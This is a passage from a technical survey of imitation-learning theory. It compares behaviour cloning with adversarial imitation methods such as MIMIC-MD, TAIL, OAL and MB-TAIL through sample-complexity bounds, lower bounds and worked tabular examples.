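The learner needs D₂ because every demonstration in D₁ stays within the cells that D₁ covers. A count of uncovered paths in D₁ would therefore always be zero, and the estimate would miss that part of the expert's behaviour. The omitted probability can grow with every step and add up to order |S|H²/N over an episode, which is BC's rate.

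Xu and colleagues illustrate the estimate with a two-step Reset Cliff that has two good states. Each draw gives state 1 with probability 0.01 and state 2 with probability 0.99. Of 100 demonstrations, 97 visit state 2 twice, two go from state 1 to state 2, and one goes from state 2 to state 1. The split puts one of the two demonstrations that start in state 1 in each half, and puts the one that goes from state 2 to state 1 in D₂.

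| Step and state | True probability | Raw counts | Transition-aware estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, state 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Step 1, state 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Step 2, state 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Step 2, state 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Total error | | 0.02 | 0.01 |

At step 1, D₁ contains both states, so the new estimate is exact. At step 2, D₁ lacks state 1, so the estimate there is the count in D₂, one in 50. The raw count happens to be exact in that cell, so the new estimate is worse there, though better overall. Its entries for step 2 add up to 1.01, so it isn't a probability distribution. The argument that bounds the gap by the estimation error still applies, because it works for any target.

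The improvement is larger on Standard Imitation. Once D₁ contains every starting state, it covers every path the expert can take, and the estimate has no error. In the two-state example, the targets change from 0.4 and 0.6 to the true values of 0.5 and 0.5. The expert's policy then has a loss of 0, while the policy that errs on 20% of its visits to the first state has a loss of 0.2, so the two no longer tie.

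With 20 equally likely states, 100 steps and 200 demonstrations, matching the new estimate gives an expected gap of about 0.05 if the learner breaks ties at random, compared with 6.1 for vanilla AIL and 0.002 for BC. BC's gap is still the smallest because it copies actions from all 200 demonstrations, while the exact part of the estimate uses only the 100 in D₁.

### Why the error falls faster

Let q_h be the probability that the expert has met at least one state missing from D₁ by step h. D₁ has N/2 demonstrations, so its expected missing mass is at most 8|S|/(9N) at each step. Adding this up over h steps gives

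expected q_h ≤ 8|S|h/(9N).

The learner has to count only this part of the expert's distribution. Let p_s be the probability that the expert is in state s at step h after following an uncovered path. These probabilities add up to q_h instead of 1. Estimating them from the N/2 demonstrations in D₂ gives an expected error of at most

Σ_s √(2p_s/N) ≤ √(2|S|q_h/N),

and replacing q_h with its bound gives 4|S|√h/(3N).

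The rate improves from 1/√N to 1/N because two small factors multiply. One factor of 1/√N is the usual sampling error, and the other appears because the probability that the learner has to count is itself of order 1/N. Summing √h over the steps gives about (2/3)·H^(3/2), so the total error is at most about

8|S|H^(3/2)/(9N).

In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations, the bound on q_h rises from 0.002 at the first step to 0.18 at the last. The bound on the counting error rises from 0.003 to 0.027 and adds up to 1.8 over all steps. With raw counts, the bound on the counting error is 0.045 at every step.

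With few demonstrations, D₁ may cover almost nothing. The learner then counts nearly the whole distribution in D₂, and the error is at most H√(2|S|/N), which exceeds vanilla AIL's bound by a factor of only √2. Leaving out constants, the combined guarantee is

expected gap ≤ min{ H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N }.

At N = 10,000 the two terms are 4.5 and 2, so the bound is 2. The terms are equal at N = |S|H, or 2,000 demonstrations. The table leaves out constants and caps each bound at 100, the largest possible gap.

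| Demonstrations N | BC | Vanilla AIL | AIL with the transition-aware estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Solving |S|H^(3/2)/N = ε for N gives an expert sample complexity of |S|H^(3/2)/ε. Under this bound, reducing the gap to 1 takes about 20,000 demonstrations, compared with 200,000 under the bounds for BC and vanilla AIL.

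Remark 4.1 in the October 2021 version of the preprint by Xu and colleagues misprints the sample complexity of the raw-count estimate as |S|H²/ε. The ε should be squared, as it is in the paper's summary table and proof. The square is also needed for the remark's claim that the new estimate is better when ε ≤ √H, which follows from comparing |S|H^(3/2)/ε with |S|H²/ε². With the misprinted rate, the new estimate would be better for every ε.

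### Three algorithms

Rajaraman and colleagues devised this approach for their algorithm MIMIC-MD, where MD stands for minimum distance. The learner copies the expert's action in every cell that D₁ contains, so it follows each covered path with the same probability as the expert and loses no reward there. In the remaining cells, it chooses actions so that its frequencies on uncovered paths match the counts in D₂ as closely as possible.

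MIMIC-MD could also copy the actions recorded in D₂ without weakening its guarantee. The proof requires only that the expert's policy is among the candidates and that every candidate copies the actions in D₁. On Standard Imitation, this change would reduce MIMIC-MD's gap to the size of BC's.

The 2020 paper wrote the matching problem as a polynomial of degree H in the policy's action probabilities, which is hard to minimise in general. Rajaraman and colleagues' 2021 paper on known transitions used the state-action probabilities as the variables instead. The dynamics and the copying rule then become linear constraints, and a linear program can find the optimum in polynomial time.

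TAIL (transition-aware adversarial imitation learning) uses the same estimate but lets the learner consider every policy, including those that depart from recorded actions. Xu and colleagues solve the resulting min-max game in rounds:

- The learner finds the best policy for the current reward table by ordinary planning.
- The adversary adjusts each entry of the table in proportion to the remaining mismatch.
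- After the last round, the learner averages the state-action distributions of all its policies and divides by the state probabilities to get a single policy.

TAIL has the same sample complexity as MIMIC-MD, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires at least on the order of |S||A|H²/ε² rounds, which is 400,000 in the running example with ε = 1.

Xu and colleagues designed TAIL mainly to save memory. By their count, the linear program stores |S|²|A|²H² numbers and TAIL stores |S||A|H, or 16 million versus 4,000 in the running example. They left MIMIC-MD out of their experiments because it ran out of memory, with 128 GB available, at horizons of 100 steps or more.

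The comparison overstates what a practical implementation would save. TAIL's figure covers the reward and policy tables but not the transition probabilities, which add another |S|²|A|H numbers, or 80,000. Most entries in the linear program's constraint table are zero, and a solver that stored only the nonzero entries would need about as much space as the transition probabilities.

Replay estimation, by Swamy and colleagues, replaces the exact calculation with simulation. The learner trains a BC policy on D₁ and runs it many times in a simulator. As long as an episode stays in cells that D₁ contains, the BC policy behaves exactly like the expert, so these episodes serve as extra demonstrations. For paths that leave those cells, the method uses the counts in D₂.

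A function M(s,h) marks the cells where BC can recover the expert's action. In the tabular case, M is 1 if D₁ contains the cell and 0 otherwise. Allowing values in between extends the method beyond tables. The method weights each simulated path by the product of M over all its states so far, and each path in D₂ by 1 minus that product. It needs the product, not just M at the current state, because BC can have the right action for a state at step 50 and still reach that state too often or too rarely if D₁ didn't cover a state it visited at step 10.

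Replay estimation gives the same target as the exact formula when the marks are 0 or 1 and simulation is unlimited. Simulating only a limited number of episodes adds more sampling error. By the same calculation as for raw counts, this error stays within the order of the bound if there are at least N²/(|S|H) simulated episodes, which is 50,000 in the running example.

Swamy and colleagues relate the new guarantee to those of the two older methods:

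new bound = (bound for AIL) · √( (bound for BC) / H ).

In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations, this is 4.5 × √(20/100) = 2. BC's bound divided by H is the largest fraction of the total reward that BC might lose. If that fraction is small, the demonstrations show the expert's action almost everywhere the expert goes, so the learner has little left to estimate from noisy counts.

### What no algorithm can beat

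Two lower bounds limit how much knowledge of the dynamics can help. Rajaraman and colleagues proved one of order |S|H/N in 2020. Their proof uses Standard Imitation with rare starting states, each with probability 1/(N+1). The dynamics are the same whatever the expert does, so knowing them gives no information about the expert's actions. A learner that starts in a state missing from the data has to guess at every step. In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations and 19 rare states, a learner's average loss is 0.035. BC does equally well, so knowing the dynamics doesn't help on this problem.

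The 2021 lower bound is of order H^(3/2)/N. Rajaraman and colleagues explain it with a four-state problem. At each step in state 1, the agent moves to state 2 with probability 1/N and otherwise stays there. In state 2, the red action leads to state 3 and the blue action leads to state 4, where the agent then remains. State 3 gives a reward of 1 per step and the other states give none. The expert's action in state 2 is an independent coin flip for each step.

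With 100 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the data contain no visit to state 2 at about 36 of the 99 steps where the choice matters. The learner knows the dynamics exactly, but it can't know which action the coin flip chose for the expert at each of these steps. Given the data, the expert's total reward therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.017.

A wrong guess can help as well as hurt, since a learner that chooses red where the expert chose blue earns more than the expert. The errors partly cancel, so their sum grows as the square root of the number of unknown coins. If every wrong guess lost the remaining reward, as on Reset Cliff, a learner guessing at random would lose 0.09. The cancellation accounts for the difference between H^(3/2) and H².

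Uncertainty about the expert's value limits how well a learner can imitate the expert. Suppose a learner could always earn at most ε less than the expert. The learner never sees rewards, so this guarantee must also hold if the reward function is 1 − r instead of r, which changes a policy's value from V to H − V. If the learner earned over ε more than the expert under r, it would earn over ε less under 1 − r, which would break the guarantee. The learner's value under r must therefore be within ε of the expert's. Anyone who knows the dynamics and r can calculate the learner's value, and so estimate the expert's with error at most ε. The unseen coins limit how accurate any such estimate can be, and therefore how small ε can be.

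The reduction also works in the other direction. If a method can estimate the expert's value to within ε for every reward function at once, the policy that minimises the largest estimated shortfall has a gap of at most 2ε. When the transitions are known, imitation is therefore about as hard as estimating the expert's value for all rewards simultaneously.

### How much of the problem is still open

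The upper bound for these algorithms is |S|H^(3/2)/N and the lower bound is H^(3/2)/N, so the two differ by a factor of |S|, although papers often call the algorithms minimax optimal. Rajaraman and colleagues state the lower bound for three or more states and prove it by constructing an instance with exactly three. Xu and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, writing that TAIL matches the lower bound "in terms of H and ε". Swamy and colleagues call the full tabular bound optimal, including its factor of |S|, but the three-state result doesn't establish this.

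When many copies of the three-state problem are placed side by side, their errors have independent signs and partly cancel. This suggests a factor of √|S| instead of |S|, so the copies do not obviously supply the missing factor.

The 2020 lower bound, |S|H/N, grows in proportion to |S| but only linearly with H. In the running example, ignoring constants, it is 0.2, the other lower bound is 0.1, and the upper bound is 2. Since the upper bound is √H times |S|H/N, the unexplained gap between the upper and lower bounds is never more than a factor of √H.

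The two lower bounds also apply to different quantities. The 2020 bound is on the expected gap, averaged over data sets. The 2021 bound is on the gap for a single data set, which is at least of order H^(3/2)/N with constant probability (2.5% in the proof). This does not imply a large expected gap, because if the expert is not optimal, gains on some data sets can cancel losses on others. On the four-state problem, the 2021 paper gives a policy whose expected gap is only of order H/N, up to a logarithmic factor, for every expert. The best rate for the expected gap, the measure used here, therefore lies between |S|H/N and |S|H^(3/2)/N.

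Some later lower bounds concern other settings. Li and colleagues prove lower bounds for AIL with general model classes, expressed in terms of variance and the size of the class. These bounds do not determine how the rate depends on the number of states in a tabular MDP.

With only two states, Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) prove that MIMIC-MD's expected gap is at most of order H·log(H)/N, which matches the lower bound of H/N up to a logarithm. When the data contain both states at a step, the learner knows the expert's whole policy there, and errors in the estimated state distribution cannot grow when the learner propagates it through the known dynamics. When one state is missing, its probability is very likely no more than about 1/N, up to logarithms. The raw counts then give both states' probabilities to about the same accuracy, so errors from earlier steps do not carry over. With three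 states, one can be missing while the observed frequencies of the other two are still off by order 1/√N, so the counts no longer remove earlier errors in this way.

### When the expert is known to be optimal

Knowing that the expert is optimal does not help an offline learner in the worst case. It can help when the dynamics are known, because the four-state argument relies on an expert that sometimes chooses the worse action. If only state 3 has a reward, an optimal expert always chooses red, and a single visit to state 2 reveals its whole policy.

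Rajaraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that works on the four-state problem for any reward under which the expert is optimal. In a simplified version that matches only the last step, the learner chooses red in state 2 as often as the expert did across all recorded visits to that state. If the expert chose red in six of ten visits, the learner chooses red with probability 0.6 at every step. The learner's probability of ending in state 3 may be too high or too low on any one data set, but its average over data sets differs from the expert's probability by only about 1/N.

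If the expert is optimal, a small average loss implies a small loss on most data sets. The learner can never earn more than the expert, so the loss is never negative, and by Markov's inequality it exceeds 100 times its average with probability at most 1%. The full algorithm applies the same idea to short blocks of steps, and with probability 0.99 its gap is of order H·log(NH)/N.

MIMIC-MIXTURE extends the idea to any MDP, but for only one target state at one step. It considers policies that copy a given set of known expert actions. Among these, it finds the policy that reaches the target most often, with probability P_max, and the one that reaches it least often, with probability P_min. It then plays the first policy with probability α and the second otherwise. If the expert reaches the target with probability P_E, the ideal mixture is

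α = (P_E − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

P_E is unknown, and estimating it by the fraction of demonstrations that reach the target can put α below 0 or above 1. Clipping α to [0, 1] then creates a bias of order √H/N. MIMIC-MIXTURE instead estimates the numerator and denominator of α from the same randomly thinned set of demonstrations. This keeps α between 0 and 1, and the mixture's average probability of reaching the target differs from P_E by only about 1/N, regardless of the horizon.

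For three-state MDPs with an optimal expert and reward only at the last step, combining MIMIC-MIXTURE with MIMIC-MD gives a gap of order 1/N, up to logarithmic factors, with probability 0.99. This bound does not grow with H, but it isn't horizon-free in the sense used earlier, because the total reward here is at most 1. It is still an improvement, because an error of order √H/N is unavoidable on such problems if the expert need not be optimal.

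The method does not extend easily to more states or to rewards at every step, because the mixture depends on the target. A policy that matched the expert's average probability for all states at once would have an expected gap of order |S|H/N, which is the 2020 lower bound. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether such a policy exists. They also suggest that practical algorithms that exploit the expert's optimality could do much better on long tasks, but their proofs cover only these small problems.

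### Do these methods count as adversarial imitation?

In their 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues write MIMIC-MD and GAIL as versions of the same min-max problem:

min_π max_r [ Ṽ_r(π^E) − V_r(π) ].

Here V_r(π) is the learner's value under reward r, and Ṽ_r(π^E) is an estimate of the expert's value. Using raw counts for this estimate gives GAIL's version, and using the transition-aware estimate gives MIMIC-MD. On this view, vanilla AIL has the right structure but estimates the expert poorly. GAIL fits this form only loosely, because its Jensen–Shannon objective is not a difference of expected rewards.

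In the 2020 paper, however, Rajaraman and colleagues called MIMIC-MD a "hybrid approach" and "fundamentally different" from matching state distributions, because it depends on copying the recorded actions. They conjectured that ordinary distribution matching could not reach the same rate, and Swamy and colleagues later confirmed this with an H/√N lower bound.

TAIL has the same rate without the copying rule, so the rule itself is not essential. TAIL also fits the definition of AIL used here.

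But TAIL still depends on cloning, because it calculates the exact part of its target from the behaviour of a BC policy on the paths where BC knows every action. The learner could not calculate this part without the recorded actions. A lower bound by Moulin and colleagues is consistent with this. They study imitation from features alone in MDPs with linear structure, where the learner does not see the expert's state-action pairs, and show that it needs on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics.

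The faster rate therefore gives only qualified support for AIL over BC. When the transitions are known, an adversarial method can have a better worst-case guarantee than BC at every sample size, but the proofs depend on the method also using what BC learns about the expert's actions. They don't cover GAIL or other methods that match raw counts.

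## Unknown dynamics: buying fewer demonstrations with more interaction

Most of the guarantees for AIL so far assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. Engineers rarely know them, but they can often let the learner act in the environment and record where its actions lead. Sample complexity then has two parts: the number of demonstrations the expert must give and the number of episodes the learner must play, which is zero for BC.

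The learner still sees no rewards and cannot query the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* calls this setting inverse reinforcement learning, to separate it from methods that query the expert along the learner's own trajectories. Interacting with the environment directly reveals only the dynamics, not what the expert would do. AIL needs the dynamics to infer earlier actions from later states.

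Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound for learners that query the expert does not rule out improving on BC here, because it applies only to learners with no more practice episodes than BC has demonstrations. The methods below may play thousands of times as many.

The early AIL methods FEM and GTAL avoided interaction by estimating the dynamics from the demonstrations. This takes a very large number of demonstrations, because they show only the actions the expert takes. Xu and colleagues calculate that FEM needs an extra |S|³|A|H⁸/ε⁵ demonstrations and GTAL an extra |S|³|A|H⁶/ε³. In the running example with ε = 1, these come to about 10²⁰ and 10¹⁶.

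### Learning the policy and the penalties together

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, proposed the OAL algorithm, which plays AIL's min-max game while it explores. Each round has four steps:

- The learner plays one episode and updates its estimate of the transition probabilities.
- It scores every action by the total penalty it expects from there on, minus a bonus that is larger for actions it has rarely tried.
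- It multiplies each action's probability by exp(−η · score), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.
- The adversary changes the penalty on each state-action pair in proportion to how much more often the learner visits it than the demonstrations do, keeping every penalty between 0 and 1.

Both players use no-regret updates, which bring a player's average loss over many rounds close to that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, even if the opponent keeps changing. The updates also take little computation, since the learner never has to solve a complete planning problem within a round.

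After K rounds, the average gap of the K policies is at most of order

√(|S|²|A|H⁴/K) + H√(|S|/N).

The first term covers both players' regret and shrinks with more interaction. The second is the error in the estimated expert distribution, which also limits vanilla AIL and which interaction does not reduce. Shani and colleagues prove a bound with a larger second term, H^(3/2)·√(|S||A|/N). In their 2021 preprint, Xu and colleagues reduce it to the form above for deterministic experts.

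Setting each term equal to ε gives |S|H²/ε² demonstrations, as for vanilla AIL, and |S|²|A|H⁴/ε² episodes of interaction. OAL's demonstration bound is therefore lower than BC's only when ε is above 1. At ε = 10 in the running example, it is lower by 18,000 demonstrations, but the bound on interaction is 800 million episodes.

An imitator aims to stay close to the expert, so it may not need to explore. Shani and colleagues tested this by running OAL with and without the exploration bonus on a tabular problem, averaging over 400 runs for each number of demonstrations. The learner lost less reward during training with the bonus, even when its initial model of the dynamics came from the demonstrations. They also note that BC is enough when demonstrations are plentiful.

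*Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDP without exploration assumptions* (Viano, Skoulakis and Cevher, 2024) shows that one of the two players can use its best response instead of a cautious no-regret update. This simplifies the game but does not change the error from raw counts.

### Exploring without rewards

MB-TAIL, which Xu and colleagues proposed to improve on OAL, separates exploration from imitation by first building a model of the environment and then imitating the expert inside that model. The first stage uses reward-free exploration, in which the learner gathers data without any reward function. Given any reward function afterwards, the learner must be able to produce a policy within ε of the best one for it, without further interaction.

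AIL needs a closely related property called uniform policy evaluation: for every policy and every reward function, the policy's value in the model is within a small error of its true value. To see why every reward function matters, write d^(π,P̂) for the state-action distribution of policy π in the learned model P̂. Then

‖d^(π,P̂) − d^π‖ = max_w [ value of π in the model − value of π in the environment ],

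where w ranges over all reward tables with entries between −1 and 1, and both values use w as the reward. A model that was accurate for only one reward function could still be wrong about which states the learner visits. AIL's adversary might then pick a penalty table for which that error is large, and the true reward is unknown anyway.

Exploration methods usually use their own reward. The algorithm in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) gives the learner a reward of 1/(c + n) for a state-action pair it has already visited n times at that step, where c is a constant. This encourages the learner to try pairs it has visited less often. Some pairs may remain poorly explored because every policy has only a tiny chance of reaching them, but for the same reason errors there hardly affect any policy's value.

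### MB-TAIL step by step

MB-TAIL adapts the transition-aware estimate from the previous section to unknown dynamics:

1. It splits the demonstrations into halves D₁ and D₂ and trains a BC policy on D₁.
2. It plays this policy in the environment for n′ episodes to estimate how often the expert follows covered paths, as replay estimation does in a simulator, and uses D₂ for the other paths.
3. It plays another n episodes using a reward-free exploration algorithm called RF-Express and estimates the transition probabilities from them.
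4. It runs TAIL inside the learned model, choosing the policy whose distribution there best matches the estimate from step 2.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for ε below 1 and up to logarithmic factors, this needs

- |S|H^(3/2)/ε demonstrations,
- n′ = |S|H²/ε² episodes with the clone, and
- n = |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes of exploration.

In the running example with ε = 1, the clone plays about 200,000 episodes and the exploration algorithm about 800 million. Nearly all of the interaction therefore goes into learning a model that is accurate everywhere, rather than into estimating the expert.

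Three errors contribute to the final gap. Let ε_EST be the error in the expert's estimated distribution d̃, let ε_RFE be the largest error the model makes about any policy's distribution, and let ε_OPT be the amount by which the chosen policy π misses the best match. By the triangle inequality,

gap ≤ ‖d^E − d̃‖ + ‖d̃ − d^(π,P̂)‖ + ‖d^(π,P̂) − d^π‖.

The outer terms are at most ε_EST and ε_RFE. As with known dynamics, the expert's own policy was also a candidate, so the middle term satisfies

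‖d̃ − d^(π,P̂)‖ ≤ ‖d̃ − d^(E,P̂)‖ + ε_OPT ≤ ε_EST + ε_RFE + ε_OPT.

Adding everything up gives

gap ≤ 2ε_EST + 2ε_RFE + ε_OPT.

More demonstrations reduce ε_EST, more exploration reduces ε_RFE and more computation reduces ε_OPT. Unlimited interaction cannot make up for a poor estimate of the expert, although some interaction can improve that estimate, as step 2 shows.

The same argument works for other combinations of estimator and exploration method. With raw counts, for example, the learner would need as many demonstrations as OAL but fewer episodes by a factor of H. MIMIC-MD does not fit the framework because both its estimator and its optimisation procedure rely on the exact transition probabilities.

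### The price of a demonstration

The table compares the worst-case bounds for the running example, leaving out constants and logarithms. The figures at ε = 1 are at the edge of the range that MB-TAIL's theorem covers.

| Method | Demonstrations, ε = 1 | Episodes, ε = 1 | Demonstrations, ε = 0.1 | Episodes, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 200,000 | 0 | 2 million | 0 |
| OAL | 200,000 | 80 billion | 20 million | 8 trillion |
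| MB-TAIL | 20,000 | 800 million | 200,000 | 80 billion |

At ε = 1, MB-TAIL needs 180,000 fewer demonstrations than BC but plays 800 million episodes, or about 4,400 for each demonstration saved. This ratio is roughly |S||A|H/ε, so it rises as the allowed gap shrinks, reaching about 44,000 at ε = 0.1.

Whether the extra interaction is worthwhile depends on whether the learner practises in the real world or in a simulator. If a robot takes ten seconds per episode, 800 million episodes last about 250 years. A simulator that runs 10,000 episodes a second finishes them in 22 hours, and an engineer might accept that to avoid collecting 180,000 human demonstrations. Bad episodes must also do no damage. Reward-free exploration visits states the expert avoids, which could be dangerous for a car or a surgical robot.

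Logarithmic factors also reduce the saving. MB-TAIL's theorem multiplies the number of demonstrations by log(|S|H/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. With δ = 0.1 this factor is about 10, which raises 20,000 demonstrations to 200,000. The high-probability bound for BC also grows, to about 500,000, so the saving is a factor of about 2.5 rather than 10. On the Reset Cliff rebuilt for each N, BC's exact gap already falls to 1 at about 16,500 demonstrations. The rates show that MB-TAIL's advantage grows with the horizon, but they do not establish that it needs fewer demonstrations at these sizes.

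### What the simulations found

In their 2021 preprint, Xu and colleagues gave BC, OAL and MB-TAIL the same demonstrations, and let OAL and MB-TAIL also interact with the environment for up to about 2,000 episodes. MB-TAIL did better than BC on Reset Cliff, but BC could do better on Standard Imitation. MB-TAIL also outperformed OAL with the same amount of interaction.

This split matches the results for known dynamics. On Reset Cliff, the learner can find out through interaction which actions lead to the bad state, but on Standard Imitation, interaction gives it no information about the expert's actions.

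The 2023 paper repeats the Reset Cliff comparison with 100 demonstrations and 20 runs, adding FEM and GTAL. MB-TAIL overtook both after more than 500 episodes of interaction. These numbers are tiny compared with the worst-case bounds, which suggests that exploration on Reset Cliff is much easier than the bounds imply. Xu and colleagues caution that neither test problem is necessarily hard for interaction, so the runs do not test how the amount of interaction needed scales.

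### When exploration takes exponentially many episodes

Random exploration also does badly on Reset Cliff. With two actions, the learner has one chance in two of avoiding the bad state at each step. It reaches step 31 in a good state about once in a billion episodes, and would need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, episodes to get through all 100 steps. A bonus for untried actions solves this by letting the learner repeat the early actions it knows are safe and experiment later in the episode.

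In larger problems, even a good exploration strategy may fail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that on some problems standard AIL algorithms need on the order of |A|^H episodes just to reduce the gap to the expert's value to half the maximum possible value. This is consistent with the polynomial bounds for OAL and MB-TAIL because those bounds depend on the number of states, which must grow exponentially with H in any problem that requires this many episodes under every exploration strategy.

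Their remedy is to start practice episodes from states in the demonstrations. One of their algorithms, MMDP, works backwards from the last step. To learn what to do at step h, it places the learner in a state that the expert visited at step h, takes one random action and then follows the policies it learned for the later steps. Each episode tests a single action, so the learner never has to find a long sequence of correct actions by chance. The number of episodes needed becomes polynomial in H and depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and reward functions.

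Practice from the expert's states can also improve on BC when later mistakes are predictable. Swamy and colleagues describe a corridor with three rows, where the learner earns rewards as long as it stays out of the bottom row and the expert always keeps to the middle. Suppose the policy for the second step sometimes moves down by mistake. BC copies the expert at the first step, so the later mistake puts the learner in the bottom row. With MMDP, the learner discovers the mistake in its practice episodes and moves up at the first step, so the mistake only returns it to the middle row.

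However, errors can compound as they do for BC, because MMDP trains on the expert's states. It guarantees a gap of at most H² times the average training error. To guarantee a gap of ε, that error must be at most ε/H², and the bound on the total number of episodes becomes |A|²H⁸/ε², ignoring constants and logarithms. In the running example with ε = 1, this is about 4 × 10¹⁶, far more than MB-TAIL's 800 million. Restarts are therefore more helpful when there are too many states to explore than in a small table.

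Swamy and colleagues also propose FILTER, which starts some episodes from expert states and others from the usual starting states. Its bound is the smaller of an H² term that depends on the error on expert states and a term linear in H that depends on the error in ordinary episodes. They could not prove how quickly mixed training reduces either error.

Restarts require a simulator that can place the learner in a chosen state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot. They also do little to make up for missing demonstrations, because the learner can restart only from states that appear in the expert data. Swamy and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce interaction, complementary to work on needing fewer demonstrations.

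### Does imitation need a model of everything?

In the worst case, no reward-free exploration method can use far fewer episodes than RF-Express. Ridel and Cohen prove that, for small enough ε, any such method needs on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes, which matches the known upper bound up to logarithmic factors.

The hard problem starts in a state where the agent can wait for any length of time before moving down a branching tree to one of many leaves. At a leaf, each action leads to one of many absorbing states with almost equal probabilities, which depend on the time of arrival. The learner is not told which absorbing states will carry rewards, so it must measure small differences in probability for every leaf, every action and a large share of the possible arrival times.

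Imitation is much easier on the same problem. If the expert is deterministic, one demonstration shows when to leave the starting state, which leaf to visit and which action to take there. The agent's later actions don't change its state, so if the later rewards depend only on the state, BC has no imitation gap after one demonstration and no interaction. The lower bound therefore applies to the tool that MB-TAIL uses, not to imitation itself.

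The derivation of MB-TAIL's error also uses less than the tool provides, since it needs the model to be accurate only for the expert's policy and the one the learner finally chooses. But the learner chooses its policy after exploring. If the model is wrong somewhere, the optimiser may select a policy that appears to match the expert only because of that error. A model that is accurate for every policy rules this out.

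On some problems, exploration close to the expert's path is enough. On the Reset Cliff built for 10,000 demonstrations, a learner with that many can follow the recorded actions and guess in missing cells. The next state shows whether a guess was right, because the demonstrations never visit the bad state. With two actions, one visit to a cell is enough to identify the expert's action. A practice episode is then almost as useful as a demonstration, except at the last step, where no next state follows. After 90,000 practice episodes, the gap falls from 1.65 to about 0.0005. The learner needs about one practice episode for each demonstration it replaces, instead of thousands, but like the lookup rule for RBAS MDPs, this approach is no substitute for a general method.

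A shorter list of possible rewards could also help. If the reward comes from a known list of moderate size, the leading term in Ridel and Cohen's bound falls to |S||A|H³/ε², or 40 million episodes in the running example with ε = 1. But the bound has a second term of |S|²|A|H⁴/ε, which is 80 billion at ε = 1, so it improves on RF-Express's bound only when ε is below about 1/H. Their guarantee is also for finding the best policy for each reward on the list, so using it for AIL would need a further argument.

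There are few lower bounds on interaction for imitation itself. Li and colleagues observe that earlier information-theoretic lower bounds focused on demonstrations, and they prove one for interaction that contains the factor exp(−N), where N is the number of demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations this factor is already about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The bound shows that a learner with very few demonstrations may need a great deal of interaction, but it is almost uninformative for a learner with thousands.

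Moulin and colleagues prove a lower bound on interaction of order dH²/ε², where d is the number of features that describe a state and H is the effective horizon of a discounted problem. The bound does not shrink with more demonstrations, but it applies to imitation from features alone, where the learner cannot use BC. No such bound can hold when the demonstrations include actions, because BC reaches any gap without interaction if it has enough demonstrations.

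This leaves open how much interaction an imitator needs in tabular problems when it has between |S|H^(3/2)/ε and |S|H²/ε demonstrations. With |S|H²/ε demonstrations, BC needs no interaction. With |S|H^(3/2)/ε, |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes of interaction are enough for MB-TAIL, but none of these lower bounds shows that an imitator needs close to that many.

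## Time-independent policies, random experts and large state spaces

Most of the bounds so far allow the expert to use a different policy at every step, but many experts use the same one throughout. A driver, for example, usually reacts to a red light the same way in the third minute of a trip as in the fortieth. If the learner knows that the expert's policy doesn't change, an action recorded at one step is useful at every step, which removes most of AIL's advantage in long episodes.

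### One table for all steps

Take a deterministic expert with a single table. BC can copy an action recorded at any step, so it errs only in states that appear nowhere in the demonstrations. Let q_s be the probability that an expert episode visits state s at least once. By the same calculation as for the missing mass, the probability that a new expert episode includes a missing state is at most

Σ_s q_s · (1 − q_s)^N ≤ 4|S|/(9N).

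In every other episode, BC does exactly what the expert would do from start to finish. An episode that includes a missing state costs at most H, so

expected gap ≤ 4|S|H/(9N).

With a separate table for each step, the sum runs over |S|H cells instead of |S| states, and the bound becomes 4|S|H²/(9N). In the running example with 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 0.089 for one table and 8.9 for separate tables.

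*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* proves a result of this kind for any finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's. The learner minimises the log loss, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/N,

where R is the largest possible total reward. The older analysis had an extra factor of H.

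The proof treats a whole trajectory as one data point. Minimising the log loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the expert's distribution over trajectories, and standard theory bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the estimated and true distributions by 2·log(|Π|/δ)/N. Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. When the expert is deterministic, the squared distance is at least a quarter of the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. That probability is the same whether the learner or the expert controls the episode, because each trajectory on which they agree throughout is equally likely either way. Moving from the expert's states to the learner's therefore adds no extra factor of H.

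The older reduction by Ross and Bagnell averages errors over steps, so it can count one gap in the learner's knowledge many times. Suppose the learner is wrong in one starting state of Standard Imitation, where episodes start with probability 0.001, and then errs at all H = 100 steps. The average error rate δ is 0.001, so the bound δH² allows the learner's expected return to fall 10 below the expert's. The actual shortfall is at most 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.

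The new bound depends on H through both R and the number of policies on the list. With 20 states and two actions, a single table allows 2²⁰ policies, with a logarithm of about 14. A separate table for each of 100 steps allows 2²⁰⁰⁰, with a logarithm of about 1,386. With R = 100, δ = 0.1 and 10,000 demonstrations, the bound is 1.3 for the single table. For separate tables it is 111, which is uninformative. When the policy is a table and the expert is deterministic, using the log loss doesn't change the algorithm, which still copies recorded actions, so the improvement comes from pooling the steps and from a better proof.

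### What remains of AIL's advantage

The next table compares these rates with vanilla AIL's in the running example. It leaves out constants and caps each bound at 100.

| Demonstrations N | BC, separate tables | BC, one table | Vanilla AIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
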